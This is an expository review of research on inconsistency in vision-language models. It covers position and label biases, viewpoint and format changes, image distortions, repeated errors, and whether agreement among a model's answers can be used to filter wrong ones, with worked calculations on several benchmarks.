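*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) provides a rough upper limit on run-to-run variation in open models. It tested nine models on the same questions with clean and distorted images, using settings that make a model's output deterministic. One distortion, autocontrast, stretches an image's brightness range and often changes very little. It changed whether the models were right on only 0.4% of questions from MMBench, a general test of visual perception and reasoning, and 0.9% of questions from MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. These figures would have been higher if the models' answers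 had varied much between runs, so run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain inconsistency rates of 40% or more at temperature zero, although models that run on a company's servers may vary more.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be guessing. If it gives three options probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33%, it will pick the first every time at temperature zero, but a tiny change in the wording could lead it to pick another. *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how probabilities shifted in 13 models when the options were reordered. Even when the answer stayed the same, its probability moved by an average of 8 percentage points in general-purpose models and 5 points in decision models, which choose from a fixed list and return a probability for each option. To detect guesses that repetition at temperature zero would miss, a tester needs to look at the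 probabilities or repeat the question at a higher temperature.

### A preference for one position

Suppose a tester shows a model photographs of two rooms and asks which room has more chairs, then asks again with the photographs in the opposite order. The model always picks the first photograph:

| Rooms | Order | Right answer | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (5 chairs), study (2) | Kitchen first | First | First | Right |
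| Kitchen (5 chairs), study (2) | Study first | Second | First | Wrong |
| Office (3 chairs), library (8) | Office first | Second | First | Wrong |
| Office (3 chairs), library (8) | Library first | First | First | Right |

The model is right on exactly one version of every pair, so its accuracy is 50% and its inconsistency rate is 100%. It isn't guessing at random, and it would give the same answers if the test were repeated.

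With three options, the result also depends on how the tester reorders them. If the tester reverses the list, a correct option in the middle stays there, so a model that always picks the first option gets both versions wrong. If the correct option is equally likely to be in each position, two-thirds of that model's pairs are inconsistent and one-third are both-wrong.

Real models can come close to the extreme case. Wang and colleagues presented each pair of spectra in both orders, so the first spectrum was the right answer half the time. On tables of the silicon data, GPT-6 Luna's decision interface chose the first spectrum 82% of the time. It therefore chose the second in only 18% of its answers, and those answers can belong to at most 36% of the pairs. In the other 64% or more, it must have chosen the first spectrum in both orders and been right exactly once. The same calculation gives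 a minimum inconsistency rate for each model:

| Model | Chose the first spectrum | Minimum inconsistency when the order is swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, decision interface | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 65% | 30% |
| d3-nano | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning | 53% | 6% |

These figures come from tables of numbers, so they don't show how strongly the same models favor the first of two photographs.

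A common remedy is to ask with the options in both orders and average the probabilities. This barely helped d3-nano, which chose the first spectrum 60% of the time without averaging and 58% with it. On the gold data the figures were 69% and 70%. The model apparently responded to the order of the spectra in the data, which reversing the options doesn't change. A tester who shuffles only the options could easily miss such a preference.

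Other models do respond to the order of the options. When Li and colleagues reordered them, the general-purpose model Qwen3.8-27B changed 24.2% of its answers, but its accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points because gains and losses nearly canceled out. A tester who compared only the two accuracies would have missed nearly all of these changes. The 24.2% is an upper limit on the inconsistency rate because it includes changes from one wrong answer to another. The decision model d3, which is based on Qwen3.8-27B, changed only 4.8% of its answers, so further training can remove much of this sensitivity.

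In that test the letters stayed in place while the options moved, so a preference for the first position would look the same as a preference for the letter A. Li and colleagues separated the two by changing the labels and keeping the options in the same order. One decision model, JEV-27B-VL, changed 2.2% of its answers when numbers replaced the letters and 14.3% when the letters ran in reverse order, so it must have been responding to the letters.

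### Directions from the wrong viewpoint

A question about two views often requires the model to work out how a direction changes between cameras. A model that skips this step may answer "left" because the word appears in the question or because it would be correct from the other camera.

To find out where models go wrong, Yeh and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash to draw maps of scenes from All-Angles Bench. Each model had to place the objects on a 10-by-10 grid and mark every camera with a dot and an arrow. Both could reconstruct a scene moderately well from one view, but they struggled to align two views and often put a camera in the wrong place or pointed it the wrong way. These errors carried over into questions about direction, such as where a person walking in View 1 would be heading in View 2. In the April 2025 results, GPT-4o scored 35.8% and Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 33.0%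 on ordering the cameras around a scene, about the same as guessing.

This makes misplaced cameras a plausible cause of inconsistent directions, but the evidence consists of selected examples. A map that a model draws on request may have little to do with how it answered the original question. The maps also don't show whether a model copied a direction or calculated the wrong one.

Copying can produce a both-wrong pair (WW) in one benchmark and an inconsistent pair (IC) in another. The green scissors, for example, point toward the camera in View 3 and left in View 4. A model that repeats the direction stated in the question answers "toward the camera" for View 4 and "left" for View 3, so it gets both versions wrong. In a mirrored pair, such as the refrigerator seen from the stool and then from the oven, a model that gives the same answer twice is right at most once.

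A better control would compare objects that point the same way in both views with objects whose direction changes. A model that copies would do well on the first group and badly on the second, while a model that can't detect the object would do badly on both.

Yeh and colleagues used a similar control for counting. They chose 55 scenes in which at least one camera showed everyone, then cropped the footage so that no single view did. Models usually counted correctly when one view was enough but often failed on the cropped versions. GPT-4o sometimes answered those with the highest count from any single view. It did substantially better on them when prompted to describe each person and match the descriptions across views. InternVL2.5-38B, which already counted well, gained little from such prompts and sometimes did worse. This suggests that GPT-4o failed largely because it didn't match people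 across views, though it could when prompted.

### The same content in another form

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave 15 models the same questions as text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of the two. A model might fail the picture version simply because it misread the words. The researchers therefore also asked each model to transcribe the picture, and analyzed separately the questions it had transcribed perfectly.

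Some of the questions were new puzzles that the models could not have seen in training. Each puzzle gives a few equations, such as 2A + B = 15, and asks for the value of a final expression. These are the results for puzzles that the models transcribed correctly:

| Model | Right as text | Right as mixture | Right as picture | Same answer in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 98.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% | 91.9% |
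| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 87.2% | 87.9% | 75.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 39.3% |

Qwen2.5-VL-32B was 12 percentage points more accurate on text than on pictures, so at least 12% of the text-picture pairs were inconsistent, even though it could read the pictures. GPT-4o-mini was about equally accurate in every form but often failed on different puzzles in each one.

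GPT-5-mini's conflicting answers may come from a few unrelated errors rather than from the form of the question. If its errors in the three forms were independent, it would get all three right on 91.5% of puzzles, which is almost exactly how often its answers matched. The study doesn't include a repeat test that could rule this out.

The transcription check is also limited because the model transcribes the picture in response to one prompt and solves the puzzle in response to another, so it could read the picture correctly the first time and misread it the second. To address this, van Sprang and colleagues also told the models to transcribe the picture before solving the puzzle. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on picture puzzles by 10 points but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by 5, so misreading can't be the whole explanation.

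Surprisingly, the font made little difference, but most models did better with colored text than with black. Low resolution hurt Claude Haiku 4.5 mainly because it made the words harder to read. Between the highest and lowest resolutions, the model's rate of perfect transcription fell from 94% to 57%, and its consistency fell from 76% to 54%.

The researchers also found that models were more consistent when their internal representations of matching words and images were more alike. Differences between these representations might explain the inconsistency, but the finding is a correlation across models, and nobody has tested whether making the representations more alike would make a model more consistent.

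### Small changes to the image

Saxena and colleagues count "harmful flips", in which a right answer becomes wrong after a distortion, and "helpful flips", in which a wrong answer becomes right. If the clean and distorted images form a pair, the two kinds of flip add up to the inconsistency rate, and the difference between them is the drop in accuracy:

| Change to the image | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Inconsistency rate | Drop in accuracy |
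|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, mild distortions | 1.79% | 1.05% | 2.84% | 0.74 points |
| MMBench, strong distortions | 6.33% | 1.78% | 8.11% | 4.55 points |
| MMBench, upside down | 12.4% | 2.0% | 14.4% | 10.4 points |
| MMMU-Pro, mild distortions | 2.16% | 1.74% | 3.90% | 0.42 points |
| MMMU-Pro, strong distortions | 4.47% | 2.82% | 7.29% | 1.65 points |
| MMMU-Pro, upside down | 8.3% | 4.1% | 12.4% | 4.2 points |

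Noise or blur adds no information about the scene, so when a model's answer changes from wrong to right after such a distortion, the improvement is most likely luck. The original answer probably rested on weak evidence, and a small disturbance was enough to change it.

Saxena and colleagues take the smaller ratio of harmful to helpful flips on MMMU-Pro as a sign that models rely less on the image there. Their other results support this, since removing the images lowers the models' scores by an average of 12 points on MMMU-Pro and 47 on MMBench. But the ratio is weak evidence by itself. The models get about 64% of MMMU-Pro questions wrong even with clean images, compared with 12% on MMBench, so far more answers can flip from wrong to right.

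How bad an image looks to a person does not reliably predict how many answers will change. Severe darkening lowered accuracy on MMBench by only 1.6 points, while a mild "glass blur", which disturbs fine detail, lowered it by 8.1. Saxena and colleagues suspect this is because models process an image in small patches, and rearranging a patch's contents does more damage than changing its brightness. They did not test this explanation.

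Mirroring an image also creates some faulty pairs, because it can reverse the correct answer to a question about left and right while the benchmark keeps the original answer key. Some answers counted as harmful flips after mirroring may therefore be correct.

### Prior knowledge and HallusionBench's decision tree

A model may also ignore the image and answer from prior knowledge. Guan and colleagues built HallusionBench partly to detect this. They compare a model's answers to two versions of a question and use a decision tree to label each failure. "Language hallucination" means the model relied on prior assumptions, and "visual illusion" means it misread the image.

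The first version depends on the kind of question. If the question can't be answered without an image, the first version uses the original image and the second an edited one. If general knowledge could be enough, the first version has no image, and the second has an original or edited one. The main branches are:

| First version | Second version | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original image: wrong or uncertain | Any result | Visual illusion |
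| Original image: right | Edited image: uncertain, or wrong with a different response | Visual illusion |
| Original image: right | Edited image: wrong with the same response | Language hallucination |
| No image: wrong | Original image: right | Language hallucination |
| No image: right or uncertain | Original image: wrong or uncertain | Visual illusion |
| No image: right | Edited image: wrong with the same response | Language hallucination |

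A third label, "mixed", covers failures that fit neither description.

One example used a map with Delaware and Arizona swapped. Without an image, GPT-4V correctly answered that Delaware was the farthest north of the states in question. It gave the same answer when shown the edited map, where that was no longer true. Under the decision tree, this error counts as a language hallucination.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the label is inferred from two answers. GPT-4V might have missed the edit, or misread the map and happened to give its original answer again. A model that fails on the original image might have read it correctly but reasoned badly, or it might have guessed. Guan and colleagues are cautious in places, for example when they write that a failure "could be" a visual illusion.

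The labels are weak evidence of why a model failed, because random guessing produces them too. On yes/no questions that need an image and whose right answer changes after the edit, a model that answers by coin toss gets both versions right in 25% of pairs. In another 25%, it is right on the original and wrong on the edited image. It has therefore given the same answer twice, so the tree labels the failure a language hallucination. In the remaining 50%, it is wrong on the original, which the tree labels a visual illusion. One-third of its failures are thus labelled language hallucinations and two-thirds visual illusions, although the model has no prior knowledge and never looks at the image.

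When people graded GPT-4V's answers, 21.9% of its failures were language hallucinations, 46.2% were visual illusions and 32.0% were mixed. Without the mixed cases, the split is 32% to 68%, almost the same as the coin-tosser's, so it is no evidence for either mechanism. The match doesn't mean that GPT-4V guessed, because it was much more accurate than a coin and many HallusionBench questions have a different structure from those in the coin-toss calculation.

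Li and colleagues used a more direct check for a related problem, in which a false description in the prompt contradicts the image. They asked models about each false claim separately, as a yes/no question. Decision models rejected 86.5% of the claims, so they could usually detect the error. Yet when the prompt for the actual task included a claim they had rejected, they still failed 21.5% of the time. Instructing them to consult the image first reduced this to 14.7%. For claims they had accepted, the same instruction only reduced the error rate from 55.0% to 52.4%.

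The instruction therefore helped mainly when a model could detect the contradiction but followed the text anyway. The same check would work for prior knowledge. In the map example, a tester could ask where Delaware appears on the edited map. If the model locates it correctly but still calls it the farthest north, it read the map correctly but did not use it in its answer.

### Changing one thing at a time

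Two versions of a question can differ in more ways than intended. When Wang and colleagues converted their tables from wavelength to photon energy and sorted the rows from low to high, they also reversed the order of the spectrum. To separate the two effects, they restored the original row order and kept the energy values. GPT-6 Luna with low reasoning then improved from 80% to 89% on comparisons between silicon spectra that asked about wavelength, so part of its apparent trouble with converting units came from the row order.

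For a question about several photographs, a tester could use these versions, each of which differs from the primary question in one respect:

| Version | What changes | What a high inconsistency rate suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | Random variation between runs |
| Reorder the options | Only the order of the options | A preference for a place or letter |
| Reorder the images | Only the order of the photographs | A preference for an image's position |
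| Reword | Only the wording, with the same right answer | Sensitivity to wording |
| Remove the image | Only the image | Little by itself, since the question may now be unanswerable |

When reordering the images, labels such as "View 1" have to stay with their photographs, or the question will refer to a different scene.

The repeat test provides the baseline for the next three versions. For each question, let r be the chance that the model gets the primary version right and s the chance that it gets the changed version right. If each run is independent, the primary version disagrees with its own repeat at a rate of 2r(1 − r), and the changed version at a rate of 2s(1 − s). The rate between the two versions is r(1 − s) + s(1 − r). Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates leaves

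excess inconsistency = (r − s)²

For example, if r is 90% and s is 60%, the two versions give inconsistent outcomes 42% of the time. Asking the same version twice gives inconsistent outcomes 18% of the time for the primary question and 48% for the changed one. The average is 33%, so the change itself accounts for only 9 percentage points. The tester can average this excess over all questions, but must repeat both versions to calculate it. Repeating only the primary question would give a baseline of 18% and make the effect of the change look like 24 points.

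If the model also picks four chairs when it is given no photographs, its right answer to the primary question is no evidence that it counted them. The nine models that Saxena and colleagues tested answered about 88% of MMBench questions correctly with images and about 41% without, so this problem affects a large share of right answers even on a test that depends heavily on vision.

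## What does it mean when a model is wrong both times?

A both-wrong pair (WW) can have at least four causes. Suppose a dining room is labeled as having five chairs, and a model picks four from the options three, four and five, then picks four again after the tester swaps the photographs. The model may have guessed twice. It may have missed the same chair each time because the table partly hides it. It may answer four for every dining table, whatever the photographs show. Or the room may hold four chairs, and the annotator counted a stool as the fifth.

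| Cause | The two wrong answers | A further check |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated guesses | Match only by luck | Repeat the question several times |
| One stable misreading | Usually match | Make the hidden chair easier to see |
| A habit that ignores the image | Match | Remove the photographs |
| A wrong answer key | Match if the model is reliable | Have people recount the chairs |

Comparing the two wrong answers mainly helps to separate guessing from the other causes. If a model guesses evenly among k options on a same-answer pair, two wrong guesses match with probability 1/(k − 1), which is half the time with three options and a third with four. If the pair is yes/no, two wrong answers always match, so the comparison adds nothing.

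The 200-pair example has 70 both-wrong pairs. If the model guessed evenly among three options every time, the two wrong answers would match in about 35 of these pairs, give or take 8. If 60 match, a rough estimate can assume that the model has one stable wrong answer for a share s of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Then s + (1 − s)/2 = 60/70, so s is about 71%, or 50 pairs. This estimate is too high if the guesses favor one wrong option over the other. For example, independent wrong guesses that favor one option 80% of the time would match in 68% of cases, rather than 50%.

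The tester also has to check which letters the model picked, because a model that always picks A might answer "three" and then "five" when the options are reshuffled, which looks like guessing.

As models improve, wrong answer keys can account for a larger share of their both-wrong results. If both keys are wrong in 2% of pairs, they explain at most a fifteenth of these results for a model with a both-wrong rate of 30%, but up to half for a model with a rate of 4%. When several strong models give the same answer and it is marked wrong, the key is worth rechecking, although models can also misread a question in the same way.

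### Is a repeated error better evidence than a repeated success?

In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) argue that a repeated wrong answer is stronger evidence of a stable internal representation than a repeated right one. They tested GPT-3.5 on text alone, having it translate or paraphrase a question and then answer both versions. In their example, a model names Morocco's capital as "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German. The two answers agree, but both are wrong because the capital is Rabat.

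A model could learn a country's correct capital separately from English and German texts. It is much less likely to learn the same wrong capital separately from each, so matching errors suggest that both answers come from a single false belief.

Suppose a model gives a certain answer to each version of a question with probability q. The probability that it gives that answer to both versions is q if the replies come from one shared source and q² if they come from separate sources. A match on that answer therefore favors the shared source by a factor of 1/q.

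Suppose a model answers four-option questions correctly 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, so that it picks each wrong option about 6.7% of the time. Giving the same right answer twice favors a shared source over independent answers by a factor of only 1.25, while giving the same wrong answer twice favors it by a factor of 15. But if the model picks one wrong option 60% of the time, the factor for that option is only 1.7.

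GPT-3.5 repeated its right answers more often than its wrong ones. Some of this gap came from randomness, since a similar one appeared when the researchers asked the identical English question twice. But the gap was larger across different versions of a question, and Ohmer and colleagues conclude that the model probably reached many of its right answers separately for each version.

### What a repeated error means when there is an image

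The argument applies only partly to images. Two versions of a visual question usually share a language and much of their wording, so a model may have learned one wrong answer from text and give it whenever that kind of question comes up. The repeated error still suggests a stable source, but that source needn't be a representation of the scene.

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 27 classic optical illusions, asking opposite questions about each picture, such as whether two shapes are the same size and whether they are different sizes. GPT-5, a model from 2025, got both right in 61.2% of pairs, both wrong in 31.1% and only one right in 7.7%. Its two answers were therefore nearly always consistent with each other, even when both were wrong. Its error consistency (κ), calculated from the average accuracy, is about 0.83.

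The researchers also altered the pictures so that the familiar answer became false. GPT-5 got both questions right for 91.7% of the original illusions and 4.5% of the altered ones. When the researchers removed the surrounding shapes that create the illusion, the same kind of alteration lowered its score only from 96.6% to 52.2%. GPT-5 could often see the difference when nothing in the picture resembled a famous illusion, so its stable errors on the altered illusions most likely came from memory. Other models behaved differently, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the altered illusions than on the originals.

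Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its score on altered size illusions by 64 percentage points but lowered its score on the originals by 84. Sun and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the model can see the change once it stops relying on memory. That may be right, but a model that switched its default answer from "same" to "different" would produce similar results.

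### Distances that stay the same and are wrong

A model can fall back on a default answer even for ordinary photographs, which have no famous answer to recall. *Consistent Yet Wrong* (Bhat and Yamasaki, 2026) introduces ViewDiag, a benchmark built from 176 pairs of objects in 80 indoor and outdoor scenes. Each pair appears from 2 to 10 viewpoints, and the model has to estimate the distance between the two objects in meters, for a total of 1,308 questions. The true distance is the same from every viewpoint, so a model that estimates it well will give stable answers, but so will a model that gives the same default number each time.

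| Model | Average error | Share of answers giving the model's most common distance |
|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 4.59 m | 1.0% |
| DepthLM | 5.77 m | 3.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 m | 19.4% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.40 m | 29.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 m | 40.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.79 m | 55.5% |

ZoeDepth estimates depth directly and has no language model. DepthLM is a vision-language model adapted to measure depth. The other four are general-purpose models, and none of them is among the strongest of 2026.

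LLaVA-1.6 gave the same distance in 55.5% of its answers. Two of its answers picked at random from the benchmark would therefore match at least 31% of the time (0.555²), even if they were about different objects in different scenes. Agreement at that level between two views of the same objects is not evidence that the model estimated the distance from the images.

Some of the contrast with ZoeDepth may come from rounding, since a depth estimator calculates decimals and language models often give round numbers. The average errors also depend heavily on 295 questions about outdoor driving scenes, where Qwen2-VL-7B was off by an average of 16.6 meters, compared with 1.0 meter in real indoor scenes. The table pools all the scenes, so it is more direct evidence that models repeat certain distances than of how often their answers matched for one pair of objects.

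Bhat and Yamasaki also examined the internal states of three models, using 512 cases per model in which two views led to the same answer. The states were nearly identical in SpatialRGPT, a model specialized for spatial questions, but differed noticeably in Qwen2-VL-7B and DepthLM, so a model can give the same answer from different internal states. This weakens the inference from matching errors to a stable representation but doesn't refute it, because two different photographs should produce somewhat different states even in a model that gets the distance right.

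### Reading an eye chart

In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) tested four chatbots on the "tumbling E" chart, which opticians use for people who can't read Roman letters. Each chart has 61 copies of the letter E, and the chatbot has to say which way each one points. On four of the charts, all the letters point the same way. They call a chatbot self-consistent on such a chart if it gives the same direction for every letter, whether or not that direction is correct.

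Gemini in "Fast" mode was self-consistent on 96% of these trials, but only 43.0% of its readings were correct. The gap is wider without the two mixed-direction charts, on which 68.1% of its readings were correct. On the four charts whose letters all face one way, it correctly read at least 88% of the right-facing letters, 11.0% of the left-facing ones, 1.4% of those pointing down and none of those pointing up. Weighting these four charts equally gives an average between 25% and 28%, about what a model would score by always answering "right".

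However, "Right" accounted for only 59% of Gemini's errors, and its score on the mixed charts shows that the image had some influence on its answers.

Claude's errors look more like a stable misreading. In Fast mode, it was self-consistent on every uniform chart. It correctly read all the downward-facing letters and nearly all the left-facing ones, but none of the upward-facing ones, which it mostly called "down". If it had been answering "down" out of habit, it would have misread the left-facing chart too.

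These trials differ from a paired test because a model labels all 61 letters in one reply, so it can repeat its first label without examining the rest. Wasif and colleagues also did not record the exact model version in every session, which makes it hard to apply the figures to any particular current model.

### Why ConBench found so few repeated errors

An earlier study, *Unveiling the Tapestry of Consistency in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It introduced ConBench, which has 1,000 images, each with a yes/no question, a multiple-choice question and a short-answer question about the same fact. Across the models of the time, the multiple-choice and short answers were wrong in the same way on at most 0.5% of images. The researchers concluded that models have no uniform understanding of the images they get wrong.

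The models made plenty of errors that could have matched. In ConBench's easiest category, GPT-4o got 79.4% of multiple-choice questions and 64.4% of free-answer questions right, and it got all three question forms right on 55.0% of images. So it must have got both the multiple-choice and the free answer wrong on at least 11.2% of images (100 − 79.4 − 64.4 + 55.0). The same calculation gives about 20% or more in the two harder categories. Fewer than one in 20 of GPT-4o's both-wrong pairs can therefore have had matching answers.

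A model picking at random among three wrong options would match its wrong free answer one time in three. The observed rate is so far below this that it suggests the format prevented matches. For example, a model that counts seven cats can't repeat that mistake if the multiple-choice options stop at four. Zhang and colleagues also scored free answers by comparing characters, which can count two names for the same thing as different answers.

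ViewDiag and the eye charts made it easy for a model to repeat a wrong answer, because ViewDiag keeps the question and answer format fixed and changes only the view, and the eye charts allow just four directions. The ConBench result is good evidence that errors rarely persist when the format changes from options to free text, but it provides little evidence about how often they persist when the viewpoint changes.

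### A model that always says yes

Suppose a tester asks 100 pairs of yes/no questions about what a room contains, and the model answers "yes" every time.

| Pairs | CC | IC | WW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, "yes" right in 50 pairs | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Same answer, "yes" right in 81 pairs | 81 | 0 | 19 |
| Changed answer, one "yes" and one "no" | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A model that always answers "yes" has an inconsistency rate of zero on same-answer pairs, and its accuracy on them is respectable if "yes" is usually correct. Changed-answer pairs expose the habit because the model gets exactly one question right in each, so no pair is both correct. No pair is both wrong either, so a low both-wrong (WW) share on changed-answer pairs can come from a model that doesn't use the image.

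The second row resembles LLaVA-Rad's results in *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which tested medical models on questions about chest X-rays. In one set of questions, PadChest, "yes" was right 81% of the time. LLaVA-Rad was 82.6% accurate on this set and changed its answer on only 1.5% of questions when they were reworded. On the other 98.5%, it gave the same answer even without the X-ray. Its probabilities did shift when the X-ray was missing, so it didn't ignore the image completely.

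Across models and datasets, Sadanandan and Behzadan report a correlation of −0.89 between the rate of changed answers and the share of answers that were both stable and independent of the image. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, since that share can't exceed the share of stable answers. Counting all answers that stayed the same without the image avoids this problem, and the pattern remains. On PadChest, 43% of answers from MedGemma, another medical model, stayed the same without the image. After training to make its answers to rewordings agree, 72% or 79% did, depending on how much of the model the training adjusted.

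*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model trained only to be consistent across rewordings learned to give the same answer to every question. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), a study of models that read microscope slides of tissue, the system most stable under rewording lost no measurable accuracy when the researchers removed the slide or replaced it with the wrong one.

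Ordinary training may do little to stop a model from answering from the question alone. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that a model that does this can score almost as well on the standard training objective as one that uses the image. For 46.1% of the questions in the paper's tests, at least one of five models gave the right answer without the image.

### VisualFLIP

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 687 changed-answer pairs, each with one question and two closely matched images. A program generated 515 of them. It described each scene as a list of objects, positions and values, changed one fact that determines the answer, then calculated both answers and drew both images. The changed fact could be a count, a visible property, a position or a rule, such as the angle of a mirror in a diagram of a laser beam.

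The other 172 pairs start from pictures in MathVision, an existing set of math problems. The researchers first dropped questions that seemed answerable without the picture. A model then listed the relevant objects, and people corrected the list. An image generator made the smallest edit that would change the answer, such as relabeling an 8 kg weight as 4 kg, and people checked every finished pair.

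The benchmark has two main scores. Pair accuracy is the CC share. The collapse rate is the share of pairs with at least one right answer in which the model repeated itself. Since the right answers differ, every such pair is inconsistent:

collapse rate = (inconsistent pairs with a repeated answer) / (CC + IC)

The formula leaves out both-wrong pairs, even those with a repeated answer. Both scores come from separate conversations for the two images. The published single-image accuracies make it possible to calculate the IC and WW shares as well:

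| Model | Pair accuracy (CC) | IC | WW | Collapse rate | Inconsistent pairs with a repeated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 12.6% | 6.2% | 7.3% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 11.6% | 9.8% | 5.8% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 28.6% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 39% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 26.4% | 32.0% | 2.9% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 47.2% | 29.5% | 50.6% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2% | 39.0% | 51.8% | 53.0% | 66% |

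GPT-4o, the oldest of the 24 models tested, was inconsistent mostly because it repeated its answer after the edit. The best models of May 2026 rarely did so. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest collapse rate but got both images right in only 41.6% of pairs. It may have detected the edits but misread them. Unfinished replies may also have lowered its collapse rate, because an empty answer never counts as a repeat.

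A model can change its answer even when an edit is irrelevant to the question. Zhu and colleagues made similarly sized edits to irrelevant parts of the images and found that GPT-5-mini changed 40% of its answers, compared with 81% after the decisive edits. For Qwen3.6-Plus, the figures were 2% and 96%. A low collapse rate can therefore count as evidence that a model used the image only after checking how often irrelevant edits change its answers.

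The models also did worse when the conversation included their earlier answer. Qwen3.6-Plus got both images right in 80.2% of pairs when each image was shown in a separate conversation, but in 49.3% when the edited image followed the original in the same conversation.

### Errors that change along with the answer

Changed-answer and mirrored pairs catch a model that gives the same answer twice, but some wrong answers change when the right answer does. For example, a model that confuses near and far gets both milk jug questions wrong, yet its two answers are compatible with each other.

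Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, work out which errors escape in this way. Let φ be the rule that turns the first right answer into the second, and let e be a stable error that turns a right answer a into the model's answer. The model's two answers look compatible exactly when

e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a))

In a same-answer pair, φ changes nothing, so the equation holds for every stable error. Adding more rewordings of this kind can't help.

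Suppose a model reads every bar in a chart as 10 too high, so it reports 50 for a bar of 40. If the tester doubles the bar to 80, the model reports 90, which is not twice its first answer, so the error shows. If the tester instead adds 5 to the bar, the model reports 55, exactly 5 more than before, and the error stays hidden. For a model that reads every bar as 10% too high, doubling hides the error and adding 5 exposes it. Using both edits exposes any error that comes from multiplying by a constant, adding a constant, or both.

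Confused labels are harder to catch, because swapping labels A and B doesn't reveal the error if the model always mixes them up. On 150 charts with six labels each, Khanbayov and Kurban exposed 5.3% of label errors by swapping two labels and 44.0% by rotating all six.

They say that this eightfold gain in caught errors matches their theory, in which a swap misses 48 of the 720 ways to rearrange six labels and a rotation misses 6. But the theory predicts an eightfold drop in missed errors, which is different. If all 720 were equally likely, a swap would catch 93% and a rotation 99%. Even the rotation missed more than half of the models' real errors, so those errors must be concentrated among the kinds that these edits rarely expose.

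## Does inconsistency help to find or fix wrong answers?

At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, so inconsistency can help to check answers to new questions, which have no answer key. But it doesn't show which answer is wrong or why, a limit that *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) notes in earlier consistency tests.

How much agreement is worth depends on how often two wrong answers match. Suppose the 200-pair example (70 both correct, 60 inconsistent, 70 both wrong) consists of same-answer pairs:

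| Both-wrong pairs with matching answers | Accuracy when answers agree | Accuracy when answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| All 70 | 50% | 50% |
| 35 | 67% | 32% |
| None | 100% | 23% |

The top row applies to yes/no questions, where agreement in this example doesn't indicate whether the answers are right. Agreement can still help if the model is usually right. With 80% accuracy and independent errors, answers are right 94% of the time when they agree and half the time when they differ.

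### Abstaining when rewordings disagree

Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, used agreement among a model's answers to decide when it should decline to answer. Their method needs no access to the model's internals. A small second model is given the image and the first model's answer, and writes new questions that should have that answer. The first model then answers up to five of these, and the method counts how many replies match the original answer.

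The new questions are often not real rewordings. For the answer "water", they included "where is the surfboard?" and "what is the man surfing on?". Agreement was still related to accuracy on all three datasets tested. The table gives error rates for BLIP, one of the older models in the study, as ranges inferred from the published results:

| Dataset | All questions | Questions with five matching replies |
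|---|---|---|
| VQA v2, similar to the training data | over 14% | 8–9% |
| OK-VQA, which needs outside knowledge | over 45% | 40–45% |
| AdVQA, written to fool models | over 56% | 50–55% |

Keeping only the answers with full agreement removed a good part of the errors on familiar questions, but on the two harder datasets, at least 40% of the remaining answers were wrong.

Khan and Fu also combined agreement with BLIP's confidence scores. With the error rate held at 20%, BLIP could answer 25% of all OK-VQA questions by keeping only its most confident answers. Among questions with five matching replies, it could answer 44%, but only about 40% of questions met that condition. Requiring full agreement therefore reduced the share of the whole dataset that BLIP could answer from 25% to roughly 18%. On AdVQA, agreement hardly helped even within the questions that met the condition. Checking agreement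 makes more sense for a model that doesn't provide confidence scores.

### Errors that pass an agreement filter

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how many errors such a filter misses. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 text-only finance questions, mostly from professional exams. Each question came with three variants of one kind, such as paraphrases or reordered options. A consistency score of 1 means that all four answers agree, and the filter accepts answers that score at least 0.8.

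| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Rejected as inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The filter lowers the error rate by a third, and the odds of an error are 8.2 times higher among the rejected answers than among the accepted ones. But 60% of all errors (1,213 of 2,014) still pass the filter. If consistency were unrelated to accuracy, 90% of the errors would pass, because the filter accepts 90% of all answers. The errors that pass are still a serious problem for anyone who treats the accepted answers as verified.

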